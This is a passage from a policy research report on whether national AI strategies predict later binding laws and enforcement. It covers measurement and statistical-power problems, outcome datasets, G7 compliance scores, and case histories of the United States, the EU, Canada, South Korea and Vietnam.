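| Plan mentions it | Deliberate and true | Inadvertent and true |
| Plan leaves it out | Deliberate and false | Inadvertent and false |

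These rules don't match the definitions they started from. The example given of an opportunistic signal is a promise to involve citizens in a country where citizens have little say. Under the rules, that promise counts as inadvertent and true, because the plan mentions the subject and the conditions don't support it. A government that never raised the subject, in a country where citizens do have a say, would count as deliberately misleading.

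The researchers put ethics and governance in the "inadvertent and true" cell. By the original definitions, a plan that stresses ethics where conditions don't support it looks more like an empty promise. The study's labels for both subjects are unreliable.

Even with better rules, the study would not test whether governments acted on their stated values. It compares plans with general conditions such as judicial independence, most of which were in place before governments wrote their plans. The analysis can help explain why governments wrote what they did, but it doesn't measure whether they later passed a law, paid for an inspector or fined a company.

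### Studies that come near

No known study uses the content of national AI strategies to predict later laws, budgets or enforcement, though an obscure one may exist. A few studies include some of the elements such a test would need.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score seven countries and the EU on the design of their AI policy and how ready their institutions are to carry it out. They look at a government's whole set of official instruments instead of its most prominent document, and separate binding rules from voluntary ones. Their scores would make a reasonable outcome measure for testing whether earlier strategies predict later policy, but they cover only one point in time, and the paper doesn't run that test.

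*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a different predictor of regulation, public attention to AI. The results do not show whether attention leads to regulation or whether laws, news coverage and AI capabilities are all rising together. Any study of AI policy over time has this problem, because almost everything about AI has increased since 2017. Comparing countries over the same years avoids some of it.

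Researchers have gone further with American states, which share a constitution and a language and pass many more laws. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* covers every AI bill that state legislators introduced from January 2023 to October 2025 and relates this activity to each state's structural and political conditions. Desouza and Barda Picavet (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that richer states have more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. These studies use features of the states as predictors, not statements of their values, so they are mainly useful for deciding what a test of strategies should control for.

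### What a sound test would need

Coders who know that a country went on to pass a strict AI law may find more concern for rights in its strategy. Researchers should finish scoring the strategies before they collect the laws, or use coders who don't know which country wrote each text. Hiding the country's name matters even more when a language model does the scoring, because its training data probably include news about the laws. The strategy must also be older than the law. Malta's update was written to match an AI Act already in force, so agreement between the two is not evidence that stated values predict later action.

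*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies national strategies as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. If a researcher counts soft law as AI regulation, the same strategy can be both the predictor and the outcome. The outcome should include only binding rules and their enforcement, and it should be measured separately for each value. For human rights, it could be a legal right to challenge an automated decision, and for safety, an agency with power to test AI models. A single count of all AI laws can't show whether governments that put growth first act differently from governments that put rights first.

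A test needs a time lag because legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, so a one-year window would have missed it. A five-year window would include most laws, but it would limit a test today to strategies from 2021 or earlier, which are 46 of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded.

The first control is national wealth. If wealth has a correlation of 0.5 with how much a country's strategy says about rights, and also 0.5 with how many AI laws the country passes, the strategies and the laws will have a correlation of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) even if the strategies have no effect on the laws. EU membership needs a control because the AI Act binds all 27 members whatever their national strategies contain. Prior law needs one because a government that already has a strong privacy statute has less need to pass another, so a count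 of new laws would understate what it has done.

Researchers should also compare their forecasts with a simple baseline. According to AI Index figures in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), 32 of 128 countries passed at least one law mentioning AI between 2016 and 2023. A forecast that no country would pass such a law would have been correct for 75% of them. Reading the strategies is worthwhile only if it produces better forecasts than this baseline and than guesses based on wealth and EU membership.

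### How many countries are enough

The number of countries limits any such test. With 70 countries, a correlation passes the 5% test if it comes out above about 0.24. But a true correlation of 0.24 would come out lower than that in about half of all samples, so a study would miss it half the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship. For that, the smallest correlation they can rely on finding, *r*, is roughly the one that satisfies

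½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)) = 2.8 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

where *n* is the number of countries. For 70 countries the right-hand side is 0.342, which gives an *r* of 0.33.

| Cases | Example | Smallest correlation a study can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The jurisdictions that Prabhakar and colleagues score | 0.85 |
| 34 | The plans in the signalling study | 0.46 |
| 44 | 70 countries, with the 27 EU members counted as one | 0.41 |
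| 46 | Strategies from 2021 or earlier in Faveri and Bhasin's set | 0.40 |
| 70 | Most countries with a strategy | 0.33 |
| 194 | Nearly every country in the world | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.33 is a large effect in this setting. In a study of 70 governments, it would arise if 14 of the 35 that wrote most about rights later passed a binding law on AI and rights, compared with 4 of the 35 that wrote least. A gap of 10 against 8 could also be real, and it might matter to people in those countries, but a study of this size would almost certainly not detect it.

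A null result from 70 countries would not show that strategies are empty talk. The signalling study's figures suggest that democracy's true correlation with governance is about 0.2, and confirming a correlation that small would require data from nearly every country in the world.

Researchers can get more data from the same countries by studying individual promises, since one strategy may contain 30 of them. But they can't treat 30 promises from one government as 30 independent cases, because a change of minister may cause all of them to fail.

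### Where the outcomes could come from

The easiest outcome to obtain is the AI Index's count of laws. It covers 116 countries and territories and includes any national law with the term "artificial intelligence" in its title or text, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024*. A defence budget that mentions AI once therefore counts the same as a general AI law, and the note to the 2025 edition warns that the number of laws does not capture their importance. A researcher could still start from the list and read each law to decide which value it serves.

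Hardly any binding AI law existed when governments were writing their first strategies. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer based on a Council of Europe consultation, counts 30 member states with AI strategies or policies and only 4 with a specific legal framework for AI, all of them about self-driving vehicles. A test on those countries in 2021 would have had almost no laws to compare with their stated values.

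*Introducing AGORA* describes a richer collection, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which had several hundred laws and policies when it opened in July 2024. Its compilers code each document by the risks and harms it addresses, the governance strategies it uses and the incentives it creates for compliance, so a researcher could separate laws about safety from laws about discrimination. But most of the documents are from the US federal government, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions against treating the collection as globally representative.

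Other collections have better coverage or dates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the EU and 19 countries and territories on six continents, from Chile to Taiwan. However, a test on twenty cases can detect only correlations of about 0.59 or more, and the selection leaves out the United States and China. Digital Policy Alert records the date and status of each step, which a test with a time lag needs. For instance, its entry for the *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* has one event "under deliberation" in September 2023 and another "adopted" that December. But the adopted text is a statement by G7 leaders, so a researcher would have to remove everything that isn't binding.

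Fines and inspections are harder to find than laws, and none of these collections specialises in them. To test enforcement, researchers would probably need to compile a list by hand from regulators' decisions.

### What policies name and what countries have

Until someone runs such a test, the closest evidence comes from comparing official texts with other facts. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares policy documents with countries' actual places in the production of AI. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium and chip design to data centres. It records which elements each country takes part in, through companies headquartered there or production on its territory, and which elements appear in 117 policy and regulatory documents from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories.

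The two records differ a great deal. About a third of the references in the documents are to four elements: public subsidy and investment, standards and governance venues, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. About 46 elements, a third of the total, don't appear in any document. Governments write about the visible end of the chain, such as language models and capital, and overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment that make those usable.

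Some countries' positions are also easy to misjudge. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one comes from Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four come from Vietnamese territory, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms.

For measuring values, the useful part of this work is its design. Liu and Turobov use one list of elements for both the texts and the facts, so they can compare the two item by item. A study of human rights could do the same with a list of, say, 20 protections, and mark which ones each strategy names and which ones each country's law provides. A full list would also show which protections no government mentions. Liu and Turobov also sort policies by whether governments fund, restrict, monitor, require, facilitate or merely aspire to an element. Most of the content about democracy in national strategies would fit the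 last category.

The findings transfer poorly to values because they are about industry, where companies make many of the decisions that determine a country's place in the chain. A mismatch between a country's documents and its position isn't a broken promise either. Malaysia's documents stress expanding chip fabrication, and a government has good reason to write about an industry it wants but doesn't yet have. Finally, Liu and Turobov compare current texts with current positions, so they can't show whether the policy changed anything.

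### Whether G7 governments do what they promise about AI

Each year, volunteers at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group pick some of the promises made at the G7 summit and check public sources for what each of the seven countries and the EU did about them over the following year. Full compliance scores 100%, partial compliance 50%, and inaction or contrary action 0%.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members have complied with their AI commitments at an average of 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the scoring began. He concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The 92% is the average for four of the 127 AI commitments G7 leaders have made, a total that includes some on quantum technology. The four date from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and scored 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%.

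The comparison with 78% is also misleading, because recent scores are high for every subject. Set against other commitments from the same summit, AI has only a small lead:

| Summit | AI commitments assessed | AI score | All assessed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 94% | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 1 | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 2 | 88% | 80% |

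The last two rows are from *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott) counts 332 commitments on digital subjects as a whole. The group has assessed 22 of them and found average compliance of 74%, below the figure for all subjects.

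The content of the leaders' promises matters more than the percentages, because the promises that were scored can't show whether a government that writes about rights goes on to protect them. In 2018 the leaders promised to safeguard privacy, partly by developing suitable laws, and to invest in enforcing privacy legislation. Those promises are close to regulatory action, but the group scored a different one from that summit, on retraining workers. The 2019 commitment it scored was to keep exploring ways to share research, and the two from 2025 were to keep funding AI adoption by small firms and to use AI in energy systems.

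The standard for compliance can be lenient, as it was for the G20, a larger group that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) assesses the group's promise to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its governance. Verbal affirmation could count as action, and the evidence for Argentina begins with a seminar on web accessibility. All 20 members scored 100%, so the scores can't be used to test predictions, because there are no differences between countries for the strategies to explain.

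The United States' overall score for the 2024 summit fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, after a new president had taken office. Changes of government can also affect AI strategies, which often set targets for ten years ahead (Canada's run to 2034), so a later government will decide whether to honour many of them. A predictive test should record changes of government between the strategy and the outcome.

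### What election pledges can teach

Political scientists have studied kept and broken promises for much longer, using party manifestos. They define a pledge as a commitment to a policy or result that is detailed enough to check later. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) combines research from 12 countries that uses this same definition. The published version covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns.

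Most parties that enter government keep a large share of their pledges. Parties that govern alone keep the largest share, even without a majority in parliament. In coalitions, a party keeps more of its pledges if it has the prime minister's post or if a partner made a similar pledge. Where coalitions are the norm, as in Austria and Italy, parties typically keep about half, according to The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* Yet in 31 of 33 countries in a 2008 survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

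This is some reason to expect that governments also act on the concrete promises in their AI strategies. Ministers who write a strategy are already in office, which should make its promises easier to keep than those in a manifesto. But parties answer to voters for their manifestos, while few voters will punish a minister for dropping an AI plan.

The pledge method would work only on part of a strategy, however. "We will set up a data ethics council" is a pledge, and so is a target for AI adoption by 2034. "AI should respect human rights" isn't, because nobody could say when the government had kept it. Since governments tend to write precisely about research money and vaguely about rights, a study of pledges would cover competitiveness much more thoroughly than democracy.

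An older line of research suits the vague passages better. In what Thomson and colleagues call the saliency approach, scholars measure how much of a manifesto is about each subject and compare this with later government spending on it. Counting themes in AI strategies and then looking at budgets is nearly the same method. Like every budget comparison, it would work better for research funding and safety institutes than for rights.

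Pledge researchers can also compare governing parties with opposition parties, whereas studies of AI strategies lack a comparison group. Opposition parties see some of their pledges fulfilled too, often because the government made the same promise or because any government would have done it. Only the difference between the governing and opposition parties' fulfillment rates can suggest that promises matter. Suppose 12 of 20 governments that promised an AI safety institute have created one (60%), as have 25 of 50 that made no such promise (50%). The promise has then added at most ten percentage points.

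## Case histories of strategies and the rules that followed

Until someone runs a large test, researchers can still compare a few governments' strategies with the rules they later adopted. This section covers the United States, the European Union, Canada, South Korea and Vietnam. For each, the question is what a careful reader would have forecast on the day the strategy came out: whether a binding rule would follow, which value it would protect, and roughly when.

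To reduce hindsight bias, this section counts a passage only if it commits the government to do something. General praise of trust or innovation doesn't count.

### United States: a plan against red tape, then a safety review

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It stresses growth and competition with China. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. Free speech is the right it discusses most, while privacy and civil liberties come up mainly in passages on data. On safety, it calls for research into how models work and how to control them, guidelines for testing, and plans for responding to AI failures.

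A reader of the US AI Action Plan in July 2025 would have forecast deregulation, some voluntary testing and no general AI law. Part of that was already decided, because the president signed executive orders on government purchasing, data-centre permits and AI exports along with the plan.

The archive also lists the plan itself as "enacted" on 23 July 2025, although the plan consists mostly of recommendations to agencies. A researcher who uses the archive as a source of outcomes would have to remove the plan first.

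The best evidence on what followed is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The Washington think tank checked public records on each of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The success rate is 7% if only finished work counts. It is 59% if partial work counts too, and 91% if agencies have also at least partly carried out every recommendation that outsiders cannot check. "Completed" means only that an agency has produced a public document or programme. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Commerce officials, for instance, had received 78 applications for the export programme but had not publicly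 named any priority package.

The plan was a good guide to later government action on testing but a poor one on biosecurity. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several Chinese models, as the drafters had asked, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement of the screening rules for synthetic DNA.

The plan was also a poor guide to what the administration would do about state laws. Its drafters wrote that Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes two defeats for the White House in Congress that year. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, and Republican leaders later left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

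The president then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also gives the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The task force started on time. The list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department had still not released it on 27 March, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the administration's next text by Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

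### What Washington asked of Congress

That text was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026. It is four pages long and not binding. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that it differs from the Action Plan because the administration asked Congress for specific laws.

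The framework has 27 main recommendations under seven headings.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Children and parents | 7 |
| Communities, energy and small business | 5 |
| Intellectual property and creators | 4 |
| Innovation and American dominance | 3 |
| Workforce | 3 |
| Overriding state laws | 3 |
| Free speech | 2 |

Children get the largest share of the text, and innovation ties for fourth. But two of the seven recommendations on children limit what Congress should do, by warning against vague standards and open-ended liability and by leaving states' general child-protection laws alone. The smaller sections contain the much broader demands that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI and that states not regulate AI development at all.

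Neither "human rights" nor "safety" appears in the framework, and all three uses of "privacy" concern children. Only one recommendation is directly about the dangers of the most capable models. Under it, Congress would make sure that national security agencies can understand those models and plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers.

Congress has not passed such a national standard, and its members' bills have moved away from the framework. A bipartisan House proposal in June would override state AI laws, but only for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, members turned part of a broader package into a separate bill requiring audits and transparency reports from developers of frontier models, neither of which the framework includes (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).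 By September lawmakers were more willing to regulate, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result.

### The June order and the September accord

The administration changed course before Congress did. In June 2026 the president signed an order giving the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. PPC Land, a trade news site, called the logic "structurally identical" to that of the Biden-era review he had abolished 17 months earlier. A May draft had allowed 90 days, but the president put off signing it after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the 30-day version, Fortune (2026) reported.

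The official language hardly changed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, still lists the removal of "onerous regulations" and the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the president's achievements. Someone who coded only that list would classify the government as still deregulating.

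Also in June, the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. This binding restriction on a particular product was regulatory action in the strict sense.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that made self-regulation the government's response to a series of alarming safety failures. The president called it "morally binding".

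Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. Companies will monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

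The accord had no dates, but officials and companies set some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column below adds what someone outside the companies could check.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
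| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance | Very little, since a company can "aim" and miss |

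The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording isn't law, but it addresses loss of control much more precisely than anything in the March framework.

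A reader of the Action Plan could have correctly predicted the outcome on a general AI law and which value would come first in 2025, but not the June review. The March framework did point to the review, but only in the one recommendation out of 27 that concerned the most capable models. A coder who recorded whether each subject appeared would have caught it, while one who ranked subjects by share would have put it near the bottom.

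### European Union: a forecast that improved with each document

The European Commission published its strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", in April 2018. It aimed to increase investment in AI and its use, prepare for changes to jobs, and ensure an ethical and legal framework based on the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The concrete promises under the third aim were modest ones to draw up ethics guidelines and review whether existing rules on product safety and liability still worked.

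Readers in 2018 would therefore have expected guidelines, which the Commission's expert group published in April 2019, but few would have predicted a general AI law with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

By February 2020, it was easy to predict the EU's AI law. That month, the European Commission published a white paper on "excellence and trust" that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and asked for comments. Ursula von der Leyen had already promised legislation in July 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president. The white paper closely matched the later AI Act because it was a step in making that law.

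Even after the decision to legislate, the timing was hard to foresee. Von der Leyen had promised legislation within her first 100 days, which ended in March 2020, but the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. Legislators also changed the content after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, adding separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of it was to apply later, in stages.

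| Rules | Date set in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Applied on time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Applied on time, with the Commission's power to fine a year later |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | Negotiators agreed on December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | Negotiators agreed on August 2028 |

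The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025. Companies were still waiting for the technical standards on how to comply, and dozens of European chief executives had asked that summer for a two-year pause. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

The delay affects the part of the AI Act that does most for human rights, since people are most likely to face discrimination by software in hiring, credit and welfare decisions. The rules for general-purpose models, which address the risks of the most advanced systems among other things, kept their original start date. A researcher who recorded "AI Act, 2024" as a single outcome would miss this difference, so each obligation should have its own date.

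In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw another measure, a directive it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Liability had been part of the strategy from the start. The EU did update its general rules on defective products to cover software, which helped victims somewhat.

The EU's language about rights and trust thus predicted the direction of its laws well. In 2018 it predicted their form only weakly, and it gave almost no indication of their dates.

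### Canada: a strategy without rules and a bill that ran out of time

Canada's 2017 strategy funded research and talent. It did not promise any regulation, so a reader would have forecast no AI law. Canada still has no general AI law, but the forecast would have missed a serious attempt to pass one.

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27, that would also have replaced the privacy law for companies. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended, so it lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills. Members of Parliament never voted the AI act down, so coding its outcome as "rejected" would be wrong.

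The government's priorities shifted with a change of leader, even though the same party stayed in power. Mark Carney's government did not bring the act back, and in 2025 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, made clear that he wanted less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

Canada did adopt one set of binding rules early. Since 2019, a government directive has required federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them. The directive isn't a statute and doesn't cover companies, and nobody could have predicted it from a research budget.

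Martin and Kelly (2026), in *The Global Significance of Canada's New AI Strategy*, recommend Canada's 2026 strategy to other middle powers because it treats the rule of law as a central principle of AI governance. The strategy's text partly supports this claim, since it promises a new privacy law and legal tools against deepfakes.

But a forecaster should also look at earlier bills. The government introduced a new privacy law for companies in 2020, and it lapsed when an election began in 2021. The government tried again with C-27, which also lapsed. The third attempt could still pass, and it comes from a government that has just restated the promise, but the earlier failures suggest that in Canada the parliamentary calendar has mattered more than what ministers wrote.

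### South Korea: growth first, then a general law

South Korea's national strategy of December 2019 aimed to move the country beyond its strength in information technology to leadership in AI. Its headline targets for 2030 included up to 455 trillion won in economic effects and third place in the world for digital competitiveness. One of its three areas was "people-centred AI", which covered jobs and ethics. Its principle for regulation was to permit first and regulate later.

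The study that used a topic model to sort 31 strategies classed more than 70% of South Korea's text as development, which is a fair description. Few readers would have guessed from that text that South Korea would become one of the first countries with a general AI law.

In early 2023 a committee of the National Assembly advanced a bill that included the strategy's principle of "permit first, regulate later". Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged more than a dozen bills into the AI Basic Act, which left out the principle. It passed the act on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law, and 260 of the 264 members present voted in favour.

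The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a service uses generative AI, label some AI-made content, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. Yet much of the Act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and small firms, as one would expect from the 2019 strategy.

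Enforcement is also light. The largest fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. A forecast of no general AI law, based on the 2019 text, would have been wrong, but a forecast that penalties would be too small to trouble a large company would so far have been right. A study that records only whether a law exists would miss that the strategy was a good guide to the penalties.

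### Vietnam: the law came before the strategy

On 28 August 2026 Vietnam's deputy prime minister, Hồ Quốc Dũng, signed a decision approving a national AI strategy to 2030, with a vision to 2045. The government's newspaper summarised it in Báo Chính phủ's *Chiến lược quốc gia về trí tuệ nhân tạo đến năm 2030* (2026). The aims are mostly about growth and capacity:

- By 2030, a place among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development, and at least ten Vietnamese AI brands.
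- AI support for all online public services and for handling all administrative files.
- By 2045, a place among the ten leading countries in Asia.

Vietnamese companies are to be the main force, and the strategy wants them to design products around AI from the start.

Vietnam's general AI law preceded its strategy, so a researcher can't assume that strategies come first. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026, almost six months before the strategy. The law sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to high-risk ones. Operators of systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

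Vietnam's government had approved an earlier strategy in January 2021, which aimed for a place among the top four countries in Southeast Asia by 2030. Its first task was to build a legal framework for AI, and its drafters wrote that AI should not infringe people's lawful rights and interests. The strategy therefore came before the law, as is usual, if the researcher uses the 2021 text, but after it if the researcher uses the 2026 one. The 2021 strategy forecast the law fairly well, though its drafters gave no hint that a general AI law would come before the end of 2025.

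The 2026 text could mislead a coder in two ways. Its growth targets wrongly suggest that the government has little interest in rules. The summary also names *thể chế* and AI governance as the area for a "breakthrough". *Thể chế* is usually translated as "institutions", but in Vietnamese policy writing it also covers laws and regulations. A coder who knows this could score the strategy high on regulation and conclude that it predicted a law that was already in force.

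This problem especially affects studies that use each country's latest strategy, as Antoine and Chalmers did. Once they update their collection, the 2026 Vietnamese text will replace the 2021 one, leaving no Vietnamese strategy that can be used to test whether strategies predict later rules.

### How the forecasts failed

The simplest reason a strategy fails to predict later policy is a change of government. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that covered privacy and algorithmic discrimination, among other topics. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct, because his successor revoked it after less than 15 months. A reader who used the order to forecast federal work on discrimination would have been wrong about the country's policy, even though the order reflected Biden's intentions.

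South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, survived an impeachment and the election of a president from the rival party, and it took effect on the planned date. It probably lasted because it was a statute. One person can revoke an executive order, and a bill dies when the legislative session ends, but repealing a statute takes another vote. Researchers who want to forecast policy beyond the next election should therefore record whether a strategy promises a statute, an order or a programme. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November midterm elections in the United States to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, which no one could have predicted from the Action Plan.

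Strategies also fail as forecasts because the ministries and presidents who write them often don't pass the laws. A strategy can accurately record a government's priorities and still be a bad forecast if the legislature disagrees. This can happen even when the president's own party controls the chamber, as it did the Senate that voted 99 to 1.

Companies pressed for weaker or later rules in Washington and Brussels, and got part of what they wanted in both. The American review went from 90 days to 30, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring. Both measures survived, which fits the idea that lobbying changes a rule's strength and timing more often than it decides whether the rule exists, although the EU's compensation directive did not survive. Pressure can also work toward stricter rules, as South Korean rights groups showed when they fought the "permit first"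 clause.

Incidents are the hardest cause to allow for because they are unplanned. ChatGPT's success changed the AI Act. Reports in August 2024 of sexual deepfakes of South Korean students led the Assembly, within weeks, to make even watching such material a crime. The safety failures of 2026 led to the American accord. But two of these governments responded in line with their strategies. The EU, whose strategy spoke of a legal framework, responded to ChatGPT with legal duties. The Trump administration, which had promised to keep regulation light, responded to the safety failures with a voluntary accord. A strategy might therefore be a better guide to how a government will react to a shock than to its agenda. Two cases can only suggest this, and the June order, in which the administration went further than its own plan, counts against it.

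A strategy can also forecast later rules correctly only because its drafters were describing decisions already made. This happened with Malta's strategy, Vietnam's 2026 strategy, the EU's white paper and the American orders released with the Action Plan.

Slow legislation can also make a good forecast look wrong. This table shows the time from each government's first AI strategy to its first general AI law.

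| Government | First strategy | General AI law passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | April 2018 | May 2024 | 6 years 1 month |
| South Korea | December 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years |
| Vietnam | January 2021 | December 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Canada | March 2017 | None by December 2026 | Over 9 years |
| United States | February 2019 | None by December 2026 | Over 7 years |

A study that followed each strategy for five years after publication would have included only Vietnam's law. It would have missed South Korea's by nine days, because the strategy came out on 17 December 2019 and the Assembly voted on the law on 26 December 2024.

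### What five chosen cases can show

One clear case is enough to prove that something can happen. Vietnam's strategy came after the law it appears to predict, and Canada's government pursued a law its strategy never mentioned. Case histories also include steps that a table of scores would leave out, such as the cut from 90 days to 30 between the draft and the signed order.

These five case histories can't show how often forecasts based on strategies fail. A reader using each strategy to predict whether a general AI law would follow would have been wrong about the EU (2018) and South Korea (2019), but right about Vietnam (2021), Canada (2017) and, so far, the American Action Plan. Even if the five were a random sample, two failures out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

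The five cases are not a random sample. Three of the five governments have a general AI law and a fourth tried to pass one, which is far more activity than in most countries with a strategy. When a government publishes a growth plan and then passes no AI law, the plan was an accurate guide to what followed, but researchers rarely write up such cases. The five cases therefore probably make strategies look like less reliable predictors of AI laws than they are. They may make strategies look more reliable on other questions, because all five governments publish a great deal and broken promises are harder to find where governments publish less.

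The result depends just as much on which prediction is tested. Almost all the strategies would fail if judged on predicting the date when the main rules would apply, but most, including South Korea's, would pass if judged on predicting the general balance between growth and protection.

Researchers could avoid hindsight bias by writing down forecasts now, based on texts whose outcomes are still unknown. The accord's first results are due on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. For Canada, a forecaster could estimate the probability that Parliament will pass the promised privacy law before the next election. Vietnam's 2030 targets for research rankings and public services are specific enough to check but don't cover enforcement, so a forecaster would have to add a question, such as whether regulators will have penalised any company under the AI law by the end of 2028.
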